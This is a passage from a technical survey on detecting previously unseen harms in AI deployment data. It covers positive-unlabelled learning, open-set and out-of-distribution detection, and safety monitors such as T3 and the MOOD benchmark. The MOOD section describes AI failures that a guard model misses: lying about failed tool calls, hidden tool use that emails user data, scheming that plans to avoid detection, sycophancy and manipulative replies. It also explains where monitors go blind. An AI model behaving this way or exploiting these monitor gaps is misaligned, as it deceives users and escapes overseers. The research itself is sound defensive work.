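4. Treat the resampled data as the labelled class and the deployment data as unlabelled, then estimate the share of the new class and train a classifier to recognise it.

In the coding example, the third step would increase the share of coding requests in the training data, so the extra ones in deployment would no longer look new.

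On CIFAR-10, PULSE classified 86.1% of the deployment photographs correctly. Estimating the classes separately gave 83.6%, and the best of five earlier methods for detecting new classes gave 70.4%. On 20 Newsgroups, PULSE reached 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for separate estimates. Its estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6.1 on 20 Newsgroups and 7.8 on CIFAR-100. These errors were tolerable because new classes made up between 22% and 64% of the data in these tests. If a kind of harm made up only 0.4% of the data, even the smallest of these errors would be twice its actual share.

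### When familiar uses also change in content

Known classes can also change internally. Coding requests may move from one programming language to another, so the old examples no longer represent them. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, call any change in the known classes *background shift*. They prove that the anchor condition used by Garg and colleagues is then insufficient. Every algorithm does no better than chance in some cases, even though a perfect classifier exists. The anchor documents can be used to estimate the size of a known class only if the make-up of that class hasn't changed.

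Chaudhari and colleagues replace that condition with two others. Some available classifier must separate the new class perfectly from everything known, and every type of known document in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in training. The mix of these types may change in any way, but deployment can't include an entirely new type of acceptable document.

Under these assumptions, a classifier trained to distinguish training data from deployment data would find the new class if it had unlimited data. Only documents in the new class would be certain to come from deployment, because every familiar type could come from either collection. With limited data, the classifier can miss a small new class when the mix of familiar text changes a lot. If coding requests grow from 5% to 20% of the data while C appears at 0.4%, learning to recognise code improves the classifier's performance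 far more than learning to recognise C.

Chaudhari and colleagues instead look for a classifier that flags as much deployment data as possible while flagging less than 1% of the training data. Their method, CoLOR, trains several outputs on one shared network, each to flag a different share of the deployment data and as little of the training data as possible. CoLOR then considers only the outputs that flag less than 1% of held-out training documents, and keeps the one that flags the most deployment data.

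In the example, the filter can't flag coding requests, because they make up 5% of the training data, which is over the limit. Flagging C uses none of the limit. But the filter could also flag a harmless kind of request that grew from 0.5% of the training data to 3% of the deployment data, and it would gain more from flagging that than from flagging C.

The main theorem covers a simplified case with one known class, random noise, and a linear classifier that has more parameters than training examples. When the new class is rare and the shift falls within a certain range, the ordinary approach ranks new items worse than chance (an AUC below 0.5), while the constrained approach has an AUC above 0.9. If the two collections are the same size, the theorem applies only when the new class makes up less than about 0.2% of the deployment data. A result for such a rare class is encouraging, although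 real text is much messier than this model.

The experiments used larger new classes. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, the known classes were indoor scenes and the new class was a type of outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the deployment data on average. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.07 for a random one.

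| Method | No background shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Telling training from deployment data | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Unbiased PU risk | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The simple methods were perfect without background shift, so a test with a fixed background would have shown no need for better ones. PULSE did poorly in both columns, which suggests its good results elsewhere may not carry over to smaller new classes.

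CoLOR's advantage was much smaller on text. In a test on Amazon reviews, the balance of positive and negative reviews changed and a new product category appeared. CoLOR scored 0.54 and the unbiased PU risk 0.51, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that detection became harder as the new class got smaller, especially for the other methods.

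### Acceptable uses of AI systems also change

All of these methods restrict how acceptable text may change.

| Method | What may change in acceptable text | What the new harm must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | Nothing | Absent from the training corpus |
| Garg and colleagues | The size of each known class | Absent from some documents typical of each known class |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | The whole mix, if no new types appear | Perfectly separable from known text |

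Language models are unlikely to meet even the weakest of these restrictions for long. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) expect acceptable requests to change as people get used to what chatbots can do. They also tested a detector of attempts to bypass safety training. It was trained on one month of data from 2023, and the share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

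Developers cause many of the changes in deployment data. If a company launches its chatbot in Indonesia, the chatbot will receive recipes, homework and tax questions in Indonesian, which its training corpus may not contain. If the company connects a model to a web browser, the logs will contain many web pages and error messages unlike anything in earlier conversations. Users also find new tasks as models improve. Each of these changes creates acceptable text that was absent from training, so a method that looks for new text will flag it.

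Better representations can help a classifier recognize familiar categories in new settings. In the SUN397 tests, an ordinary classifier correctly identified 72% of the known scenes after the background shifted. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave it image representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, it identified 97%. Likewise, a language model that represents a request similarly in English and Indonesian would make the Indonesian recipes look familiar. But such representations could also hide a new harm that resembles an acceptable request.

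Developers can also compare each week's requests with the previous week's within the same language and tool, since they know when they launched each one. This removes the most predictable changes, but it leaves no baseline for the first week of a launch, when unfamiliar problems may be most likely.

Some new harms don't form a separate group. After the GPT-4o update, for example, sycophancy ran through otherwise ordinary ChatGPT replies. The update changed the model's behaviour in several ways, so a comparison of replies from before and after it would probably have found many differences. A classifier trained to tell the old replies from the new ones might have picked up on vocabulary or formatting instead of sycophancy.

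### What a developer can do with a new cluster

When a new harm does form a distinct group, these methods can save auditors a lot of reading. Suppose the deployment data includes the 4,000 documents of kind C and 30,000 harmless documents in a new language, and a method flags both groups as new. About 12% of the flagged documents are of kind C, so auditors who read 24 of them at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the same chance, they would need to read about 750 documents drawn at random from all the deployment data.

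The auditors still have to decide what the new documents are. The method shows only that they are new, and most of them are harmless. A developer who blocked everything it flagged would mainly shut out people who speak the new language. The auditors can add any examples of C they confirm to the catalogue.

Finding C this way also takes time. A service that handles a million requests a day would let through about 4,000 requests of kind C daily while its developer collected a large enough sample, trained a classifier and had people read the results. That delay may be acceptable for spam. But if a single instance could do serious damage, the developer needs a method that can stop the first one, such as a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is without using any deployment data.

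## Recognising inputs unlike anything in training

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* scores how unlike the training data an input is. Open-set recognition does the same and also sorts familiar inputs into their classes. Neither needs an example of a new harm or any data from deployment, so in principle either could stop a new harm the first time it arises. Most of the research uses photographs, because researchers can easily hold back whole categories from a labelled collection and treat them as new.

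### Why classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with two classes, harmful and acceptable, can't answer "neither". It usually computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If the scores are s_h for harmful and s_a for acceptable, the probability of harm is

e^(s_h) / (e^(s_h) + e^(s_a)) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_a − s_h)).

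The two probabilities always add up to 1, and only the difference between the scores affects them.

Suppose a single number, x, describes each document. The acceptable training documents lie around x = −1 and the harmful ones around x = 1, and the classifier has learned the scores s_h = 2x and s_a = −2x. It then assigns a typical harmful document a 98.2% probability of being harmful, and a typical acceptable one 1.8%. At x = −10, the probability it assigns is about 4 in a billion billion. If kind C lies there, the classifier passes it with much more confidence than it passes ordinary acceptable text. Training did nothing to prevent this, because no training document was near x = −10.

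Flagging every input whose highest class probability is low catches some unfamiliar inputs but misses others. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that only a small fraction of images from unknown classes get low probabilities. It also discusses "fooling" images, artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network assigns to a known class with near certainty.

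### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues formally defined open-set recognition in 2013. They called the region far from all training examples *open space*. As *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) puts their definition, a classifier's *open-space risk* is

(volume of open space it labels as known) / (volume of all the space it labels as known).

*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version that counts a point as open space if it is more than a fixed distance from every training example. In the example, suppose the training documents fill the stretches from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, and the fixed distance is 0.5. Everything outside −2 to 2 is then open space. If x can range from −100 to 100, the classifier gives a known label to 200 units of space, of which 196 are open, so the risk is 98%. If it rejected everything outside −3 to 3, it would label 6 units,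 of which 2 are open, so the risk would be one third.

Rejecting everything outside −2 to 2 would bring open-space risk to zero, but the classifier would also reject an ordinary document at 2.1. Open-set methods therefore minimise a combination of open-space risk and training error.

An early method, the 1-vs-Set machine, places two parallel boundaries on either side of a class and accepts only inputs that fall between them. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that, with more than one feature, the strip between the boundaries extends forever and so still contains an infinite amount of open space.

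Bendale and Boult note that the definition of open-space risk doesn't specify how to measure distance, or what to measure it between. This choice matters a great deal for text, because two emails in different languages can share no words and mean the same thing. Volume is also a crude measure, because it counts regions where no real document would ever fall.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's own method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to a network after training. It works on the network's scores, one for each class:

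1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, and average their scores within each class. The average for hammerhead sharks, for example, includes fairly high scores for other sharks and low ones for baseballs.
2. For each class, measure how far each image's scores are from the average. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
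3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of its ten highest-scoring classes. The fitted curves convert each distance into a probability, F, that the image is an outlier for that class. Reduce the class's score by a share that grows with F and is largest for the top-ranked class.
4. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

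Suppose a document scores 5 for harmful and 1 for acceptable. Softmax turns these scores into a 98.2% probability of harm. For simplicity, we reduce only the top score, and by the full share F. If F is 0.9, the score for harmful falls to 0.5, and the 4.5 removed goes to "unknown". The probabilities become 95% unknown, 3% acceptable and 2% harmful. If F is only 0.05, the probability of harm is still 97%.

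Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network that could recognise 1,000 categories. The test set had 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than softmax with the best threshold, about 4% of the total, and 9,847 more than the network alone. The 1-vs-Set machine, applied to the same network's scores, did much worse than OpenMax, with an F1 score of 0.407 against 0.595.

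OpenMax often fails when a new class closely resembles a known one. A new species of shark produces scores much like those of a known shark, so the method accepts it. It might also accept a new scam that reads like an ordinary message from a bank.

### Classification accuracy and detection

Some of the apparent progress in open-set recognition came from better classifiers. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on some of the categories in several small datasets and used the rest as unknowns. Accuracy on the known categories correlated at 0.95 with the AUC for telling known images from unknown ones.

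Better classifier training alone improved the simplest detector, which treats a low highest probability as a sign of an unknown class. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, its AUC rose from 0.577 to 0.827. Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability gave 0.830. A leading specialised method reached 0.825 with similar training improvements.

The highest logit can contain information that softmax discards. Logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −2, but the lower pair is more typical of an unfamiliar input, because networks tend to respond more weakly to unfamiliar inputs.

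The correlation was weaker across different types of network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It was 0.88 when the unknown categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Later work found that the relationship doesn't always hold, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports an inverse relationship on large datasets.

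The best-controlled comparison is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tests 21 detectors on 56 versions of a single network design, all trained on ImageNet, using eight test sets. Detection of unfamiliar images improved with accuracy among versions below the standard version's 76% (rank correlation 0.38). Among the more accurate versions, extra accuracy made almost no difference on average (−0.08), though it clearly hurt some detectors. Krumpl and colleagues explain that some techniques for raising accuracy squeeze the highest logits into a narrower range, which makes known and unknown images harder to tell apart.

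A weak classifier may still make unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a model identified known types of seizure with only 55% to 74% accuracy. Using its highest softmax probability to detect unknown types gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, and another score gave 0.64. Developers should probably improve a poor classifier before trying a more elaborate detector, but once the classifier is good, they shouldn't expect further gains in accuracy to reveal new harms.

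The similarity of unknown classes to the known ones seems to matter more than their number. In ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, choosing unknown classes more like the known ones lowered the AUC by 5 to 6 percentage points. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

### Training on a collection of outliers

A developer can also show the network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the training loss:

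loss on known data + λ × loss on outliers.

The outlier loss is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of this loss. With ten classes, the network learns to give each one 10% for an outlier. At deployment, a low top probability then signals an unfamiliar input.

In one test, they trained a classifier on 20 Newsgroups, used sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers, and tested it on other collections of text. The AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.977, and the false positive rate needed to catch 90% of the unfamiliar text fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

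Even a detector this good would mostly flag acceptable documents in the example corpus. If it caught 90% of kind C at the same false positive rate, it would flag 3,600 harmful documents and about 48,000 acceptable ones, so only about 7% of these flags would be correct.

The choice of outliers makes a large difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ten categories of photograph as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.785, compared with 0.851 for 30 categories and 0.853 for 50. Images with added random noise didn't help, because the network memorised the noise. For text, the outliers worked better after the researchers edited them to look more like the known data, which removed some easy ways to tell them apart.

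They also concluded that the outliers don't have to resemble the anomalies that appear later. A network trained on house numbers, with ordinary photographs as outliers, became better at detecting emojis. Wang and colleagues' later results make this less convincing. On four larger benchmarks, made from ImageNet and collections of bird, car and aircraft photographs, classifiers trained without outliers detected new categories with an average AUC of 0.84. Adding photographs of places as outliers lowered the average to 0.81, although it slightly improved the results on ImageNet itself. Adding a large general collection lowered the average to 0.71. Detection was worse when the outliers were less like the test images, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the method's earlier success to outliers that happened to resemble the test data.

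Using a harm catalogue as the outliers should therefore help most with new harms that resemble the catalogued ones.

### When known harms help to detect new ones

Labelled examples of harm can also make a detector worse at finding new kinds. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared two detectors on small pictures of clothing, with tops counted as normal. One learned only from 6,000 pictures of tops and flagged anything too different from them. The other also learned from 600 labelled pictures of an abnormal kind of clothing. Both used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of tops. The table gives their recall on kinds of clothing that had no labels.

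| Kind with no labels | Tops only | With labelled shirts | With labelled sneakers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |

Labelled shirts greatly improved detection of coats, which look similar, but reduced recall on boots from 92% to 29%. Labelled sneakers helped with other footwear and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled items resemble normal ones. Shirts look a lot like tops, so the detector has to change its scores considerably to separate them, which affects its scores for other items unevenly. Labelling both shirts and sneakers restored recall on boots but not on trousers, which don't look much like either labelled kind.

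The size of the effect depends on the detector. With a different design, labelled shirts lowered recall on boots only from 98% to 90%, but recall on trousers still fell from 59% to 7%. In data on the misuse of mobile phone frequencies, labelling one narrowband attack also cut recall on a wideband attack from 99% to 38%.

This complicates the advice to start by labelling the harms closest to acceptable text. That advice came from tests of a method that uses unlabelled data, which included examples of the kinds nobody had labelled. Ye and colleagues' detectors had no such data. A developer without it could add a second detector trained only on acceptable text and flag anything that either detector flags. With shirts as the labelled examples, this would catch at least 92% of both coats and boots, but the false positive rate could rise from 5% to as much as 10%.

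Developers can run a similar test on their own catalogue by removing one category, training with and without the remaining harms, and comparing recall on the removed category. If labelled phishing emails lower recall on hate speech, they might also lower recall on a harm nobody has thought of. But good results wouldn't guarantee that the catalogue helps with every new kind of harm, since the next one may be another case like the trousers.

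### What training data can't determine

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) ask when a method can learn from known classes to detect unknown ones. They identify a necessary condition for this and use it to prove that such learning is impossible in several settings.

Inputs of an unknown class are harder to recognise when they overlap with a known class. Suppose half of the harmful documents of kind C look just like 1% of acceptable documents. If a million new documents include 4,000 of kind C and the rest are acceptable, 2,000 harmful documents and 9,960 acceptable ones look alike, so passing them all causes fewer errors than flagging them all. If there are 40,000 documents of kind C instead, 20,000 harmful documents and 9,600 acceptable ones look alike, and flagging them all causes fewer errors. The developer can't tell from the training data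 which choice is right, however many examples they collect, because none of the examples are of kind C.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that learning to detect OOD inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with the training distribution. Intuitively, any finite set of acceptable documents leaves gaps, and a new harm could lie in one of them.

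These results rule out a guarantee of detecting every conceivable harm, but they don't rule out useful detection of many real ones. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions required for their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful inputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't be a detector of harm, because an input can have either property without the other.

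| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | A request for a soup recipe | A question about a game released yesterday |
| Harmful | A phishing email like those in the catalogue | A scam that exploits a new payment system |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag both the scam and the question about the game. It would miss the phishing email, although an ordinary classifier should catch that. The harms that are hardest to detect look like familiar acceptable text, as many sycophantic replies do, and neither system is likely to catch them.

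An input can also be unfamiliar because of its style rather than its subject. Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector based on the highest logit could tell drawings and other artistic pictures of known categories from ordinary photographs. Its AUC was 0.87. For photographs of new categories, the AUC was 0.80 when the categories were quite different from the known ones and 0.75 when they were similar. So the detector was better at detecting a new style than a new kind of object. If text detectors behave similarly, they may be more likely to flag a harmless request in an unusual dialect than a new scam in standard English.

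### Choosing a threshold by comparing costs

A developer who wants to act on a probability of harm has to decide how high it must be. Suppose that missing a harmful input costs 200 times as much as a false alarm. If an input has probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of 200p and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

200p > 1 − p, or p > 1/201,

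which is about 0.5%. By this standard, the detector that was right about only 7% of its flags would still be worth using. It would raise about 48,000 false alarms, but the 3,600 harmful documents it caught would have cost as much as 720,000 false alarms.

The same calculation can show whether the cost ratio is realistic. Harm makes up 2% of the example corpus, so under this ratio, without any detector, blocking the whole corpus would be better than passing it. A developer who finds this absurd has probably given the average missed harm too much weight. Once a filter has removed A and B, harm makes up 0.4% of the remaining documents, and passing them all is slightly better than blocking them all.

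The system can also *abstain*, leaving the decision to somebody else, such as a human reviewer. If the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from a false alarm and reviewers are always right, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass inputs with a probability of harm below 0.1%, block those above 80% and send the rest for review. But if reviewers don't recognise the new harm, review only adds to the loss.

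All of this depends on p being accurate, and p is least reliable for new kinds of input. Developers check probabilities by measuring their *calibration*. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 30% of the inputs given a 30% probability of harm are harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that existing calibration methods assume later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. For a new kind of harm, developers have no labelled examples they can use to check or correct p.

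Even a threshold of 0.5% would miss kind C in the two-class example, where its probability of harm was about 4 in a billion billion. Training on outliers can cause the opposite problem, which is flagging too many inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this training improved calibration, but their method teaches a two-class network to give outliers a 50% probability of harm. With a 0.5% threshold, the system would then flag every input it treated as an outlier, including the question about the new game.

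A developer could instead estimate a single probability of harm for all unfamiliar inputs by having people read a random sample of them. If the readers found no harm in 600 inputs, the developer could use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, which would justify passing such inputs for now. But the estimate covers only the unfamiliar inputs that have already arrived, and the next unfamiliar group could be entirely harmful.

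## Tests of unfamiliarity detectors on language models

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present T3, a detector that learns only from safe prompts and flags any prompt that differs enough from them. They argue that safe prompts occupy a fairly concentrated region of the space of possible prompts, and that an attack has to leave this region to work. This is plausible for *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), which often look strange, but less so for a plainly worded question about poisons.

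### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 uses three *embedding models*, which represent each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. In each space, T3 compares a new prompt with a reference collection of safe prompts.

T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference collection. The balls are small where safe prompts crowd together and large where they are sparse. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, but this one reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test. It then records four features:

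1. whether the new prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball
2. how many of those balls contain it
3. what share of the reference prompts lie inside the new prompt's ball
4. whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all

T3 uses three embedding models to compute 12 numbers for each prompt. It then fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts to estimate how common each combination is. One version of the model is a sum of several Gaussian distributions, and the other draws a boundary around most of the safe data. A prompt with a rare combination gets a high score.

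The method reached an AUC of about 0.9 with only 1,000 safe examples, and checking a model's output every 20 tokens (words or parts of words) added at most 6% to the running time.

The last two features depend on the other prompts in the test. In a file of several thousand hateful tweets, each tweet has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe prompts. A single such tweet among ordinary requests would have a larger ball, which might contain several safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features, the AUC in four tests fell from above 0.996 to between 0.949 and 0.967. T3 may therefore do somewhat worse in deployment, where a new kind of harm is usually rare, than in the published tests.

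### Separating harm or separating datasets

The table shows T3's AUC on five of its 18 benchmarks, alongside the AUC of the best guard model in the same test. Where T3's two versions differ, the table gives a range.

| Source of harmful prompts | T3 | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 0.89 |
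| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 0.84 |

In these tests, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful ones came from the benchmark. OffensEval's prompts are tweets, which differ from instructions in length, spelling and format, so a detector could do very well on it just by recognising tweets. Such a detector would also flag harmless tweets, but the test didn't include any.

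The results partly fit this explanation. T3 did best on tweets and worst on BeaverTails and XSTest, which contain many questions people might type into a chatbot. AdvBench fits less well, because its harmful prompts are also instructions. However, many of those prompts resemble each other, which would help the two features that depend on the rest of the test.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how easily a classifier can take this kind of shortcut. Fomin combined 18 datasets, most of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations. One classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to detect malicious prompts, had an AUC of 0.996 when tested on prompts from its training datasets, but 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training. Across four language models,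 the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports larger drops for similar classifiers, whose accuracy was above 98% on familiar data and 15 to 99 percentage points lower on unfamiliar data.

Unlike those classifiers, T3 doesn't learn from harmful examples, but it is at least as exposed to the problem because it has no labels from which it could learn to ignore format.

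A fairer test takes safe and harmful prompts from the same source. OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark by Cui and colleagues, comes closest to this. Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 on 3,500 of its safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's two versions had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93, and DuoGuard, a small guard model, also scored 0.93. So T3 can separate harmful prompts from borderline safe ones when it has thousands of safe examples of the same type. The test didn't measure how many borderline prompts T3 would flag if it had learned only from ordinary instructions, which are all a developer would have when a new use of the system appears.

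Ganguly and colleagues also claim a 75% reduction in over-refusals on OR-Bench, based on what they describe as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The published values are probably instead the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. In a test on 46 prompts that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions, the value was 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, while a version of LlamaGuard missed 15%, and the figures are not evidence that over-refusals fell.

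On human-labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, T3 reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the best guard model. But the safe prompts again came from other collections, and the test counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, even those that WildGuardMix labels harmless. Some of T3's false alarms were therefore scored as correct detections.

T3 failed when safe and harmful text were nearly identical, as in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the better of two replies. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. The scores were low partly because many of the replies labeled safe were themselves toxic.

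### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, make the more modest proposal of keeping the guard model and adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they needed harms that were new to the guard model. Such harms are hard to find for existing guard models because their training sets are so large, so they trained their own guard model on a deliberately narrow set that left out seven kinds of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

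The training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, and a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model then judged how harmful each reply was. The seven kinds of failure left out were:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- **Lying about tools**, for example telling the user that a playlist exists when the function that creates it returned an error.
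- **Hidden tool use**, such as emailing the user's data to somebody without mentioning it.
- **Insecure code**, taken from research on how training on such code can make a model misbehave more broadly.
- **Scheming**, where the model's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy**.
- **Controlling replies**, which subtly push the user towards harmful actions.

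The first four have unfamiliar prompts. The other three combine familiar kinds of prompt with unfamiliar replies.

Feng and colleagues combine a guard model with a detector by adding the guard model's score to a multiple of the detector's. They choose the largest multiple that doesn't reduce recall on familiar harm, so they don't use the held-out failures to choose it. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

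| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
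| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include familiar harm.

The guard model caught almost none of the failures involving tools or code. Feng and colleagues explain that function calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard model learned to treat all function calls as safe. It did much better on controlling replies, but these may not have been entirely new to it. A language model checked the guard model's training data for each kind of failure and matched 7.8% of the conversations to the description of controlling replies, more than for any other kind, though Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to the checker's mistakes.

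The guard model also flagged half of the extremely sycophantic replies, although its training set was meant to contain no such replies. This is better than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. But some of the replies are very extreme, including one that congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people. Excessive praise for a mediocre business plan would presumably be harder to catch.

Adding the detectors helped, but a developer could get most of that gain by lowering the guard model's threshold. Without the detectors, the guard model's published average rose from 38.8% to 44.1% when it flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%.

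The benefit also depends on the model. Among guard models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter model with no detector (36.0%). With Gemma 2 27B, however, both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

A cheaper-sounding idea, training five guard models and using the highest of their scores, gave no improvement. The five made much the same mistakes.

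### What perplexity misses

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability p, based on the text before it, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict safe conversations, so that unfamiliar ones would have higher perplexity. Perplexity rises as the model gives the tokens in a text lower probabilities, and it is 4 when every token has a probability of 1/4.

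Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few unlikely ones have little effect on it. Suppose a conversation has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4 except for ten with a probability of 1/40. The perplexity is only about 4.3. If 150 tokens are that unlikely, it is about 12.6. Perplexity helps to detect sycophantic replies because they are full of unlikely, flattering words. But a lie about a failed function call may take up only one sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation.

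Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%. Function calls have a rigid format, so they may be easier to predict than ordinary conversation. If so, perplexity would make them look more familiar. Insecure code is probably hard to detect too, because code is often predictable and a dangerous line can differ from a safe one by a few characters.

### What Mahalanobis distance misses

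*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, allowing for how much the group varies in each direction. If z is a list of a model's internal activations for a conversation, μ is the average for safe conversations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

When the activations vary independently, this means dividing each activation's difference from its average by its standard deviation, then squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, if safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a conversation 10 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first direction and 10 if it differs only in the second.

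Feng and colleagues used the guard model's last-layer activations at the last token. These worked better than activations from the original language model, with a published average of 44.8% against 39.4%. But a guard model learns to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, and its activations may lose other differences. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen model in two dimensions, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own score.

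Conversations with tools or code lay further from the line. The detector improved recall most on these in relative terms, but still missed more than 90% of them. This may be because the guard model was so confident they were safe that its score cancelled out much of the distance.

A harmful input can also be closer to the average than a safe one. Ganguly and colleagues tested a simple Mahalanobis detector on AdvBench and got an AUC of 0.27, which means the detector usually ranked the harmful requests as more typical than the safe prompts.

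Because safe text is too varied for a single average to describe well, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, sort safe prompts into clusters and measure a new prompt's distance to the nearest one. They first convert a model's activations into thousands of features, only about 100 of which are active for a typical input. One of their two methods compares only the most commonly active features. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the better method had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance. Their safe data includes harmless prompts from some of the test benchmarks, so a detector is less able to score well just by telling datasets apart. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples did much better, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, so a developer who has labels for a harm would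 do better to use them.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

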